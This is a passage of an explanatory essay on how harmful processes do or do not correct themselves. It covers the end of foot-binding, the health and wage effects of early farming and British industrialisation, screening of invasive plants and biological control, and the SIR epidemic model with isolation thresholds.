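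Suppose a family values a daughter's marriage at 10 and puts the harm of binding her feet at 6. If every other family binds, the family gets 10 − 6 = 4 by binding and 0 by not binding, because an unbound daughter cannot marry. If no family binds, every daughter can marry and each family gets 10. Parents may know this and still bind, because no family can change the custom alone.

From the 1870s onwards, reformers helped families change together by forming societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons was essential, because it guaranteed that unbound daughters would have husbands. A society needed only enough families for their children to marry each other, not a majority. Each family that joined made joining safer for the next, so families' dependence on each other's choices, which had kept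 the custom in place, now helped to end it. Mackie cites a fall in the share of girls with bound feet in Tinghsien, a rural area south of Beijing, from 99 percent in 1889 to practically none in 1919.

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates have since argued instead that binding kept young girls sitting at work such as spinning, and that it declined when factory cloth made this work less valuable. This may better explain why the custom ended earlier in some villages than in others. It does not rule out Mackie's account, since a custom can persist after it stops being profitable, until enough families dare to drop it.

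Foot-binding is evidence against any simple version of the early visibility hypothesis. Seeing the harm did not stop the practice, because the girls who suffered could not refuse and the parents who could refuse had to act together. Its end also suggests that people can sometimes make a custom easier to reverse by arranging for many to abandon it at once, although women whose feet had already been bound still lived with the damage.

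Nobody can count how often culture has widened what people could do and how often it has narrowed it. A hook that people stopped using after a day leaves little trace, and a group that died out because of its customs leaves no descendants to describe them. The record supports a narrower conclusion, that people tend to abandon harmful practices when the harm comes quickly, has an obvious cause and falls on someone free to stop.

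## Who gained from farming and industry, and how long did it take?

Farming and industry eventually allowed far more people to live, and industry made many of them much richer. But Europe's first farmers were probably less healthy than the foragers before them, and British workers' wages lagged far behind output for about the first sixty years of industrialisation. Early farmers and industrial workers could rarely go back to their old way of life as easily as someone can replace a fishhook that fails.

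### The farming ratchet

Some early farmers returned to foraging. Lenton and Scheffer explain why most eventually could not. Where people are few, foraging yields plenty of food for the effort because everyone can take the best food nearby. As the population grows, each extra forager finds less, while farmers with plenty of land can clear another field that yields about as much as the last. Above a certain density, a little farming is worthwhile, and if the population falls again, people can stop.

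Population growth makes it hard for farmers to return to foraging. Suppose a territory can feed 100 foragers or 500 farmers. A group of 90 who plant a few crops can stop whenever they like. Once their descendants number 300, returning to foraging would leave 200 of them without food. This happens without anyone intending it if each generation raises a few more children than the last.

Settling down made larger families easier, since parents no longer had to carry infants from camp to camp and children could help in the fields. Larger populations came up with more improvements, such as irrigation, which fed still more people. Lenton and Scheffer cite an estimated gain of about 0.25 for this loop between population and invention. At that gain, an improvement that raised population density by 10 percent would lead to a further 2.5 percent, then about 0.6 percent, and so on, for a total of roughly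 13 percent. The loop amplified growth but could not run away by itself. More people also meant less food for each, so farmers could become more numerous without living better.

### Early farmers' work and health

Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, compared how much food people get from an hour of farming and an hour of foraging. The data come mainly from recent foragers and from farmers who use only hand tools. The hours include preparing the food and growing the grain that farmers later sow or lose in storage. Farming yielded 1,041 kilocalories an hour on average, and foraging 1,662. Farmers wait longer for their food and depend on fewer species, so a bad year hurts them more. Adjusting for delay and risk lowers the averages to 951 for farming and 1,628 for foraging.

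The first farmers probably did worse than this, because they had no metal tools and poorer crops. Only 46 percent of harvested wild einkorn wheat is edible, compared with 76 percent for the modern crop. Early foragers probably did better than recent ones, who have lost much of the richest land to farmers. But the comparison covers few groups of foragers, and their returns vary widely, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

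A forager could still gain by planting a few crops. Someone who averages 1,662 kilocalories an hour from foraging might get only 700 from the least productive hour, and would do better to spend that hour farming. This explains why people began to farm but not why they came to depend on it, since they would eventually have to give up their best wild foods too. Bowles suggests that farming groups had more children, armed themselves to protect their stores, and then took over their neighbours' land.

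Archaeologists use height as a rough measure of health because hunger and illness in childhood can stunt growth. But height also depends on genes, and many of Europe's early farmers descended from migrants. To account for genetic differences, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) used ancient DNA from 167 European skeletons to predict each person's height, then compared the predictions with estimates from the bones. Relative to these predictions, the 46 people from the Neolithic, when farming arrived, were 3.82 centimetres shorter than the 23 from earlier periods.

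If farming had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4 percent of the time. After a further adjustment for ancestry, the gap shrinks to 2.82 centimetres and that probability rises to 12 percent. The genetic scores also explain only about 8 percent of the variation in height, so this study alone is not strong evidence.

Other research mostly agrees. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, most studies find that people became shorter after farming arrived, though a few find no change or a small increase. The likely causes of the decrease are famine, narrower diets and infections that spread in permanent settlements. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes a gradual recovery over 6,000 years, or about 240 generations, based on 407 skeletons from central and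 southeastern Europe.

Hunger may be only part of the reason people became smaller. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds that people in the central Mediterranean became smaller as their population grew, and suggests that their bodies may have put energy into having children instead of growing. Farming therefore produced more people, who were probably in worse health. Whether the extra lives make up for the worse health is an ethical question.

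### How British industry fed its own growth

Before 1700, inventions such as the windmill and the printing press did not lead to lasting growth in incomes in Britain or Sweden. Over the past two centuries, income per person in both countries has grown by about 1.5 percent a year, which has multiplied it almost twentyfold. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (Nobel Prize, 2025) summarises the explanation that won the historian Joel Mokyr half of that year's economics prize. People had long known how to make many things work but not why they worked, so they wasted effort on hopeless projects such as turning other metals into gold. From the sixteenth century, science and craft began to improve each other. Research on air pressure, for instance, helped engineers build better steam engines. Britain also had many artisans who could turn a design into a product that sold.

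Mokyr's loop is a better explanation of why growth lasted than of why it began. The spinning jenny, which let one worker spin many threads at once, came from tinkering, without any help from science, as Econlib notes. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, attributes such inventions to Britain's high wages, which had risen as its manufacturers sold more to Europe and the colonies. In 1770 the jenny saved enough in wages to pay for itself in England but nowhere else.

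One machine then gave people a reason to invent the next. Cheap machine-spun yarn created work for hand-loom weavers, whose wages rose sharply until a power loom was worth developing. Steam engines pumped water out of mines, which made coal cheaper, and cheap coal made it profitable to use more engines. Moving coal and iron required better transport, including railways, which investors financed partly through a share bubble in the 1840s. The same lines then carried other goods to new customers.

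Profits paid for much of this expansion. Allen (2009) estimates in *Engels' pause* that business owners saved about 20 percent of their profits and landlords about 14 percent of their rents, while workers on average saved nothing. If a tenth of national income moved from wages to profits, investment would rise by about 2 percent of national income, so growth could speed up because workers received a smaller share of the gains.

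### Engels' pause

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent, according to Allen's figures. Allen named this long period of nearly flat wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in 1845. Wages later began to catch up, rising by 123 percent between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90 percent.

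| Period | Yearly growth in output per worker | Yearly growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Someone judging industry in 1840 would conclude that workers had gained very little from it. Wages had nearly kept up with output per worker by 1900, when output was about 2.8 times its 1780 level and wages were about 2.5 times theirs, but hardly anyone who was working in 1780 lived that long.

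Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital. New technology required more machines, buildings and housing, and employers could not easily use more workers instead. Owners of capital therefore earned more, and the profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. They reinvested part of their profits until there was enough capital, and then wages rose along with output.

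Some people gained or lost much more than average wages suggest. In Lancashire, men in cotton mills earned more after the wars with France ended, while the power loom ruined the handloom weavers, who made up a tenth of Britain's male workforce in 1820. Many weavers moved into other hand trades and drove down wages there too. Women who made lace at home could produce five meshes a minute at the start of the century. By the 1850s, steam-powered machines made 40,000 a minute, and the price of a square yard of lace had fallen from 100 shillings to sixpence. Lace buyers gained, but the women lost their living, and men operated the new machines.

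Other historians dispute the figures. Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, is more pessimistic than Allen about families and finds that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s, after adjusting for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life. *The Standard of Living Debate and the British Industrial Revolution* (2016) summarises a much more optimistic estimate by Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, in which real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850.

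Gregory Clark also argues that workers did well, and even that their incomes grew faster than output per person. *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (Clark 2005) uses the real wages of building workers, which show no trend before 1800. Much of the disagreement with Feinstein is about prices, because a real wage series depends on what workers are assumed to have bought and what it cost. Allen built a new price index from what he considered the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's, and *Pessimism preserved* reports that the resulting wage growth is close to Feinstein's. This makes Feinstein's pessimistic estimate more credible, although Allen is a party to the dispute.

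Daily wages may also be a poor guide to yearly income, since nobody knows exactly how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf avoid the problem in *Unreal wages?* by using the pay of workers hired by the year. They conclude that earlier estimates of workers' incomes during the Industrial Revolution were too low. But if people earned more partly by working more days, their gain in income overstates their gain in welfare.

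Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that workers' buying power grew more slowly than output per worker, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if what workers made became cheaper relative to what they bought. A weaver's pay might buy more cloth than before but no more bread. On this account, wages could rise slowly without a large shift of income to profits. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, cites figures from an earlier version of Crafts's work showing that wages rose by 12 percent and output per worker by 16 percent between 1770 and 1820. Both increases are small, which suggests that slow growth in output per worker also held wages back.

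### Death in the towns

Wage figures leave out the risk of an early death. Slides in the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work* give the historian Robert Woods's estimates of life expectancy at birth.

| | 1811–1820 | 1861–1870 |
|---|---|---|
| London | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Large towns | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Small towns | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| Countryside | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| England and Wales | 41.1 | 41.2 |

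Life expectancy rose in every kind of place but hardly at all nationally, because so many people moved to towns, where lives were shorter. Manchester grew from about 75,000 people in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871. A child born in a large town in the 1860s could expect to live 13.5 years less than one born in the countryside. People who moved may have felt that higher urban wages made up for this, but their children had no choice.

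Evidence on height is less clear. Roderick Floud and colleagues concluded from military records that British men born around 1850 were shorter than those born in the 1820s, which would fit worsening conditions in childhood. But most recruits were volunteers, so if tall, strong men could increasingly find better work elsewhere, recruits would get shorter even if the population did not.

### Did the process correct itself?

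Wages are the strongest evidence for self-correction. Allen's model reproduces the upturn in wages around 1840 from technology and investment alone, without trade unions or the vote. A shortage of capital had held wages down, and high profits paid for more of it. Politics may still have contributed, since Parliament's import duties kept grain expensive until 1846, and some historians blame these duties and the wars with France for part of the pause in wage growth.

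Market forces did much less about sewage. A family that paid for a good drain was still exposed to its neighbours' waste, so each family had little reason to pay, and property owners often resisted the taxes that a shared system required. From the 1840s, reformers pressed Parliament for public health laws. The Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to many working men in towns, who had more to gain from clean water. In 1875 Parliament obliged local authorities to provide sewers, and many towns also took over their water supply. Town death rates fell in the following decades. Thomas McKeown attributed most of the fall in mortality to better food, which higher wages could buy, while Simon Szreter gives more credit to local public works. If Szreter is right, much of this correction depended on political pressure.

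Factory owners faced a problem like that of the families who bound their daughters' feet. An owner who stopped employing small children might lose business to competitors who still employed them, but a law could apply to every owner at once. In 1833 Parliament banned children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers in these mills to ten hours a day. None of these workers could vote, so they depended on campaigners and on the men who could.

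Mokyr argues that technological progress sometimes corrects itself, because its harmful side effects set off a search for solutions. The Nobel Prize summary adds that this often requires well-designed policy, for example on pollution and antibiotic resistance. Even solutions shown to work can spread slowly. Doctors were slow to take up handwashing after Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician, showed that it greatly reduced deaths among mothers but could not explain why.

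Letting the people who bear the costs of a process stop it can also prevent later gains. Mokyr thinks growth lasted in Britain partly because Parliament made it harder for established groups to block new technology and easier for them to reach compromises. The weavers and knitters had little part in those compromises, and in 1812 Parliament made breaking knitting frames punishable by death. If these workers could have banned the new machines, they would have kept their livelihoods, but later workers might have stayed much poorer. Compensation would have avoided that choice, since a small part of the savings on cloth could have supported the weavers while they found other work. Cost feedback may therefore work better if it lets people demand compensation or safer methods rather than forbid the process.

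Competing firms may do more or less research than is best for society. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the other half of the 2025 prize, built a model in which firms profit by replacing each other's products. Suppose a loom earns its maker 8 a year, and a new loom is worth 2 a year more to society. The new loom's maker may earn 10 a year by taking over the old maker's 8, so firms may spend too much on small improvements. But inventors ignore the value of their work to those who later build on it, so they may do too little research. Which effect is larger varies between markets.

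### Schooling, smaller families and the need for skill

Early industry needed workers but had little need for educated ones. Allen finds that literacy and schooling hardly increased during the Industrial Revolution, and that skilled workers' pay did not rise relative to other workers' pay. So industry's dependence on workers did little to improve their lives at first.

The economist Oded Galor and colleagues argue that this changed once technology made schooling worthwhile and parents chose to have fewer, better-educated children. Smaller families weakened the balancing loop that had kept most farmers poor, because higher output no longer led to an equal rise in population. According to Lenton and Scheffer, fertility in Britain took nearly a century to fall from more than six children per woman to fewer than three. Many countries where the fall began later took less than 25 years, and China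 took 11, before its one-child policy.

Galor and Omer Moav also argue that employers came to support public schools because they needed skilled workers. They found that members of Parliament from areas where industry relied more on skilled labor were more likely to vote for the Education Act of 1902, which expanded state schooling. This is some of the most direct evidence that a growing process can give powerful people a reason to invest in others.

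Clark objects that building workers' wages do not fit theories of this kind. If industry had made skill more valuable, craftsmen's pay should have risen compared with labourers', but in building it did not. Builders' wages may be a poor guide to the value of the skills that engineers and clerks needed, but the objection makes it harder to credit industry alone for the spread of schooling. Politics is another possible explanation, since Parliament created a national system of elementary schools in 1870, three years after the Reform Act. Economic need and political power grew at about the same time, so the British case cannot show which mattered more.

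### People and animals outside the wage figures

British wage series leave out many of those who suffered for British growth. Slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships to the Americas, and nearly 2 million of them died at sea. Enslaved people grew sugar in Britain's Caribbean colonies and, later, most of the American cotton that supplied British mills. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in the 1830s, it granted £20 million to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

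Historians disagree about how much slavery contributed to industrialisation. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that its profits helped to finance British industry, while others consider them too small to have been decisive. If industry would have grown without slavery, the later benefits of industry don't justify slavery. Even if slavery was essential, those benefits went to people other than the ones who were enslaved.

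Colonised people often faced competition from new machines without being able to profit from them. British forces conquered Bengal, a major producer of cloth, in 1757. Indian wages were too low for the early spinning machines to be worth buying, but cheap factory yarn and cloth later took work from Indian spinners and weavers. Allen finds that some countries still have only as much capital per worker as today's rich countries had in the early nineteenth century, and that they produce no more per worker than the rich countries did then. The gains from industry therefore reached countries with little capital late, if at all.

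Farmed animals have fared worse as farming has become more productive. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, and keep many of them in crowded sheds. Farms need chickens to grow quickly, and can make a profit even though birds bred for this often go lame. Anyone who gives animal suffering even a small weight may therefore judge modern farming very differently from someone who counts only people.

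Later generations inherit industry's wealth and knowledge, but also its effect on the climate. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet, though he expected the change to be slow and largely welcome. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so stopping emissions does not quickly undo the warming. Lenton and Scheffer note that some industrialised countries have begun to cut their emissions while their economies grow. People not yet born cannot vote for faster cuts or demand compensation, so they depend on people alive today to act for them.

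## Can harmful species invasions be told apart in advance?

Farmers, gardeners and traders have carried thousands of species to new regions, and some have spread beyond anyone's control. Unlike Britain's industrialisation, species invasions have happened many times, so biologists can compare the species that became pests with those that did not. They can often recognise a future pest before it arrives, but only by using screening that also rejects many harmless species.

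### How an introduced species runs away

A species has to pass several stages before it does harm. Lodge, Simonin and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Analysis and Bioeconomics of Invasive Species to Inform Policy and Management*, multiply the chances of passing each one:

P(harm) = P(introduction) × P(establishment) × P(spread) × P(impact)

Here introduction means reaching the wild, and establishment means breeding there. The chance of introduction is close to 1 for a species in the pet trade, because so many pets escape or are released, but it may be much lower for one that occasionally travels on a ship's hull. *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment* (Smith 1999) cites a rule of thumb that about one imported species in ten is introduced, one in ten of those becomes established, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. That makes one pest per thousand imported species, or one per hundred if they all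 reach the wild.

Once a species is breeding, it keeps spreading as long as its gain stays above 1. Leaving its natural enemies behind can raise its gain in a new region. Suppose a plant drops 1,000 seeds, and insects and disease in its home region leave only one to grow up, so its gain is 1. If three grow up in a region without those enemies, the gain is 3, and one plant becomes 59,049 after ten generations.

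Native competitors and predators may hold a newcomer back. Ecologists long expected each additional species to make a region harder to invade, which would be a balancing loop. In 1999 Daniel Simberloff and Betsy Von Holle proposed that introduced species can instead help one another survive and spread, so that new invaders accumulate faster and faster, a process they called invasional meltdown.

*Revisiting invasional meltdown* (Ricciardi and Simberloff, 2025) describes the best-documented case, on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. Yellow crazy ants arrived in the early 1900s and stayed scarce for decades. Then they began feeding on the sugary secretions of recently introduced scale insects, and by the 1990s they had formed a supercolony. The ants killed huge numbers of the island's red land crabs by spraying them with acid. The crabs had been eating seedlings and giant African land snails,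 another introduced species. Without the crabs, leaf litter built up and the snails spread into the forest.

Such complete cases are rare. Green, O'Dowd and colleagues, in *Invasional meltdown*, call the hypothesis controversial because few studies show feedback between invaders, and Simberloff (2015) complains in *Two's company?* that many authors use the term loosely. Critics of a claimed meltdown in the North American Great Lakes point out that most of the help invaders receive there comes from one group, the zebra and quagga mussels, which helps native species about as often. Ricciardi and Simberloff reply that one very helpful invader can be enough for a meltdown. But they accept that changes in shipping largely explain how fast new species have arrived in the lakes, so a rising number of invaders is not by itself evidence that the invaders help one another.

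### How much harm invasions do

Most introduced species are not known to do much harm. IPBES's *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts*, a factsheet from the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, counts more than 37,000 established alien species and more than 3,500 with documented harm, which is fewer than one in ten. The share of all introductions is even smaller, because many species die out before anyone records them.

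The harmful minority does great damage. Rural 21, a development magazine, reports the panel's estimate that invasive species cost the world more than $423 billion in 2019, and that this cost has at least quadrupled every decade since 1970. The panel's 2023 assessment also found that invasive species had contributed to 60 percent of recorded global extinctions and were the only cause of 16 percent.

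Some invasive species decline without human intervention. An African grass, *Melinis minutiflora*, spread across parts of Hawaii by fuelling larger and more frequent fires. More nitrogen then became available in the soil, which helped the grass grow. Ricciardi and Simberloff report that the nitrogen supply later fell to its earlier level and the grass declined. The native plants did not return, and an introduced tree that makes its own nitrogen supply took over the land.

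### Screening plants before import

Until the late 1990s, Australia let in any plant that was not on a list of prohibited species. Since then, importers have been allowed to bring in only species on a permitted list. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture, an importer who wants to add a species to that list needs an assessment showing that it is unlikely to become a weed. The check now takes place before the plant enters the country, which is the only stage at which stopping it is cheap.

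The weed risk assessment, which Paul Pheloung developed and published with two colleagues in 1999, has up to 49 questions. Some cover the plant's history, such as whether it has become a weed elsewhere, and whether Australia's climate would suit it. Others cover undesirable traits, such as thorns or toxicity to animals, and how the plant reproduces and disperses its seeds. According to the Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system*, a typical answer adds or subtracts one point, an unknown answer scores 0, and some questions carry different weights. Assessors accept a plant that scores below 1, reject one that scores above 6, and hold back anything in between for further study.

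Pheloung tested the questions on 370 species already in Australia, and the assessment accepted none that experts considered serious weeds. Researchers have since tried it in other climates, on islands and on continents. *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008) reports that the assessment rejected on average 90 percent of major invaders and accepted 70 percent of harmless plants. A second set of questions cut the share of undecided cases from 27 to 10 percent.

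The assessment does worse on some plant families than on average. In Smith's analysis of the original test species, it caught 95 percent of the weeds in the daisy family and 70 percent of those in the grass family, but cleared none of the harmless plants in either. The test included few harmless plants from these families, so the true clearance rate may be above zero. Even so, the assessment may catch weeds in these families partly by rejecting nearly every plant in them.

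Hindsight could also flatter the results, because most tests use species whose behaviour is already known. Reuben Keller, a biologist, tried to avoid this with 154 fish species that people had introduced to the continental United States. He used only two kinds of information, how well the climate matched and whether the fish had already established itself elsewhere, as they stood when each species was first recorded in the country. Lodge and colleagues, who include Keller, give the results:

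| What happened to the fish | Share that Keller's method would have flagged |
|---|---|
| Failed to establish | 16% |
| Established, no harm | 22% |
| Established, minor harm | 62% |
| Established, major harm | 74% |

So people could have foreseen most of the harmful invasions from what was known at the time. But the first region a pest invades has no earlier invasion elsewhere to serve as a warning. Plant traits can partly fill this gap. Weber, Panetta and colleagues (2009) found in *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation* that the Australian system can also identify likely weeds that have no history as weeds.

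### Why a good test rejects so many harmless plants

Smith imagines 1,000 plants, 20 of which would become serious weeds, and a test that correctly classifies 85 percent of the weeds and 85 percent of the harmless plants. The test rejects 17 of the 20 weeds, but it also rejects 147 of the 980 harmless plants, or 15 percent. Only about one in ten of the 164 rejected plants would have become a weed.

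Statisticians call the share of weeds among all the plants the base rate. If b is the base rate and a is the accuracy, then

share of rejected plants that are weeds = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

The table applies this formula to 1,000 plants at 85 percent accuracy. The base rate of 77 percent comes from the species in Pheloung's original test, while Smith considers 2 to 5.6 percent realistic for plants people import on purpose.

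| Base rate | Weeds rejected | Harmless plants rejected | Weeds among rejected plants | Weeds among accepted plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 655 | 35 | 95% | 37% |
| 5.6% | 48 | 142 | 25% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 17 | 147 | 10% | 0.4% |

At a base rate of 2 percent, the test would have to be 98 percent accurate for even half of the rejected plants to be weeds, although someone who saw only the original test would expect nearly all of them to be. In *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness, with emphasis on weed risk assessment* (2007), Lonsdale, Pheloung and Caley correct for the large number of weeds in the original test and find that a plant's estimated chance of becoming a weed depends heavily on the base rate.

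The last column is more encouraging. At a base rate of 2 percent, screening cuts the number of weeds per 1,000 admitted plants from 20 to about 4.

### When screening is worth the lost trade

Whether it makes sense to reject nine harmless plants to stop one weed depends on what each mistake costs. *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States* (Springborn, Schmidt and Drake, 2011) puts the loss from an invasive plant at $6.4 to $9.3 million and the trade benefit of a new species at $0.28 to $0.41 million. The loss is about 23 times the benefit, so it pays to reject any plant with more than about a 4 percent chance of becoming invasive. The plants that Smith's hypothetical test rejects have a 10 percent chance, so rejecting them is worthwhile.

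The conclusion changes if weeds are rare enough. Suppose each admitted species brings in 1 and each weed costs 23. With the same 85 percent accuracy, 1,000 proposed plants would have these net values:

| Base rate | Admit every plant | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 954 | 842 |
| 2% | 540 | 767 |
| 5.6% | −288 | 618 |

Screening breaks even when the base rate of weeds is about 0.8 percent. Estimates for Australia fall both below and above this. Smith cites 0.23 percent for all imported species, while the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives a count of 1,366 harmful plants among 25,360 introduced ones, or about 5 percent. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about how much harm makes a plant a weed. A stricter definition lowers the base rate but raises the average cost of a weed, so it does not necessarily make screening less worthwhile.

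In 2007, Keller, Lodge and the economist David Finnoff studied screening in Australia's trade in ornamental plants. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, they found that screening pays for itself in just over ten years and saves up to $1.8 billion over fifty years. Anyone who judged the programme after five years would have seen mostly lost sales, because weeds take decades to spread.

Lodge and colleagues argue that screening pays despite the many false alarms because a weed costs far more than a typical garden plant earns. They add that gardeners who cannot buy one species usually buy another, so each rejection loses little trade. Smith cites a study of 463 grasses and legumes that experts chose as cattle feed for northern Australia. About 96 percent turned out to be of no use, 13 percent became weeds, and fewer than 1 percent were useful without becoming weeds.

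An importer has little reason to do this screening voluntarily. The nursery earns money from the sale, while farmers and taxpayers pay if the plant becomes a weed, often after the nursery has closed. By then it may be too late to remove the plant. Lodge and colleagues note that only a few wealthy countries screen imports this way, and that poorer countries would gain if exporters had to check where their species might become invasive.

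### Releasing one species to control another

Some people release a species because they want it to multiply and spread on its own. Biological control uses a pest's natural enemies against it, often importing them from the pest's home region. It has prevented hunger in some places and created new pests in others.

Cassava, a root crop from South America, feeds millions of people in Africa. In the early 1970s a South American insect, the cassava mealybug, arrived there by accident. According to UC Riverside, it was discovered in 1973 in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and spread through almost all of the continent's cassava areas. Several local insects ate the mealybug, but none could control it.

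Scientists searched South America for the cassava mealybug's enemies and chose a wasp, *Apoanagyrus lopezi*, that lays its eggs in the mealybug. They tested the wasp in quarantine before releasing it in Nigeria in 1981. Neuenschwander (1994), in *Control of the cassava mealybug in Africa*, reports that the wasp became established in 26 countries and reduced mealybug numbers satisfactorily in most farmers' fields. *Economics of biological control of cassava mealybug in Africa* puts the benefits over forty years at about 200 times the costs, with cassava valued at world market prices.

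The cane toad did far more harm than good. In 1935 Australian sugar scientists brought about a hundred toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. They did not first test whether the toads would control the beetles or what else the toads would eat. The toads could reach neither the adult beetles, which fed high on the cane, nor the larvae, which lived underground. The retired entomologist Walter Froggatt warned that the toad ate almost anything, bred all year and had no enemies in Australia. Federal officials halted further releases for some months, then let them resume. The toads have since spread across much of northern Australia, poisoning native predators that try to eat them. Ricciardi and Simberloff cite evidence that feral cats have become more common where toads have killed off the yellow-spotted monitor, a large lizard.

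The wasp's narrow diet made it much safer than the toad by creating a balancing loop. More mealybugs feed more wasps, which kill more mealybugs, and then the wasps run short of hosts and decline too. A toad that runs out of beetles eats something else, so the number of beetles doesn't limit the number of toads.

Introducing a species with a narrow diet is safe only where the species it eats are unwanted. In the 1920s Australian scientists released an Argentine moth whose caterpillars eat prickly pear cactus, after checking that it would not attack crops. It cleared the cactus from enormous areas of farmland, and Australia has no native cacti for it to harm. In 1957 others released the same moth in the Caribbean. By 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks rare native cacti. Testing in one country had shown little about the risk to another, and nobody could remove the moth once it had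 spread.

### Do ecologists judge non-native species too harshly?

In 2011 Mark Davis and 18 other ecologists argued in *Nature* that people should judge species by their effects rather than their origins. They gave the example of tamarisk, a shrub from Eurasia and Africa that American agencies spent decades trying to destroy because it supposedly used too much water. Later research found that it uses about as much as native trees, and an endangered bird nests in it. Davis and colleagues also noted that the insect thought to be killing the most trees in North America, the mountain pine beetle, is native. Most of the world's farmers depend on crops from elsewhere. In Africa, both cassava and the mealybug that eats it are introduced species.

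Simberloff and 140 other scientists replied that invasion biologists oppose only harmful non-native species, not all of them. They added that harm can take decades to appear, as it did with Christmas Island's ants. A count of harmless species therefore includes some that are harmless only so far, and people who wait for proof of harm may lose the chance to remove them.

Estimates of the total damage are also disputed. *The impacts of biological invasions* notes that later researchers judged an early, widely cited cost estimate to be biased, partly because it relied on speculative extrapolation. *Recent advances in availability and synthesis of the economic costs* acknowledges the criticism that a leading cost database leaves out the benefits of introduced species. But the database also misses many costs, such as those in poorer countries and those that are hard to price, so it could overstate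 or understate the net damage.

Lodge and colleagues think much of the dispute disappears if "invasive" means only non-native species that do net harm, as the American government defines it. People can still disagree about what counts as harm. A rancher may value an African grass because it fattens cattle, while a conservationist considers it harmful because it fuels fires.

Origin is still useful evidence. In 2012 Simberloff and colleagues estimated that experts were about 40 times as likely to consider a plant invasive in the mainland United States if it was non-native. The estimate relies on experts' opinions, so part of this gap may reflect the prejudice that Davis describes, but only a very large bias could explain all of it. The gap therefore supports screening foreign plants before import, though not removing every one that has already become established.

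## What makes an epidemic controllable?

Inspectors can stop a plant that is already a weed elsewhere, but a new infectious disease usually starts spreading before anyone has identified it. Health officials then have to reduce its gain below 1 while the outbreak is growing. Their ability to do so depends as much on whether people pass the disease on before they feel ill as on how contagious it is.

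### How immunity ends an epidemic

An infection's gain at the start, when nobody is immune or taking precautions, is its basic reproduction number, R₀. The simplest model of an epidemic divides people into those who can still catch the disease (S), those who have it (I) and those who have recovered and are immune (R), each as a share of the population:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

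Here β is how fast infected people infect others, γ is how fast they recover, and R₀ is β/γ. If an infected person infects 0.4 people a day and stays infectious for five days on average, R₀ is 2.

The number of infected people grows as long as S is above 1/R₀. With an R₀ of 2, it peaks when half of the population has caught the disease, because each infected person then meets only half as many people who can still catch it. But many people are infected at the peak, and they go on infecting others. The share who never catch the disease, S∞, satisfies

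S∞ = e^(−R₀(1 − S∞))

With an R₀ of 2, about 20 percent of people escape infection. If 80 percent become infected, the average person faces 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 exposures, and the chance of escaping all of them is e^(−1.6), or about 20 percent. In a town of 10,000, the epidemic starts to shrink after 5,000 infections, but nearly 3,000 more people catch the disease before it ends.

*Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) proves that in this model the infections after the peak cannot exceed 29.8 percent of the population, a maximum reached when R₀ is about 2.15. The paper compares the model with the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, where R₀ was about 2.3 and the authorities did little to slow the spread. The model predicted that about 29 percent of the population would catch the virus after the peak, and blood tests suggested 30 percent.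 This match is less impressive because the model also predicted that 57 percent would have been infected by the peak, whereas the tests suggested 36 percent.

Immunity acquired through infection is therefore a balancing loop that acts only after much of the harm is done. Vaccination provides immunity without the infections. If half the town had received a fully effective vaccine beforehand, the epidemic could not have taken off.

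### Isolation and hidden spread

Until a vaccine exists, officials can isolate people with symptoms and quarantine those they may have infected. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) asked when these two measures are enough. For each day after infection, they considered how infectious a person is and how likely that person is to still have no symptoms. Combining the two gives θ (theta), the share of transmission from people without symptoms, whether or not they develop them later.

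If officials isolate a fraction ε of people as soon as symptoms appear, the reproduction number falls to

R₀(1 − ε + εθ)

The people they miss infect as many others as before, while the people they isolate infect only those they met before their symptoms began. Even with perfect isolation, R₀θ infections per person remain, so the outbreak shrinks only if

θ < 1/R₀

Suppose each person infects three others, and 40 percent of those infections happen before the person spreading the disease has symptoms. Even if every patient goes into isolation on the day they fall ill, each will already have infected an average of 1.2 others, so the outbreak keeps growing.

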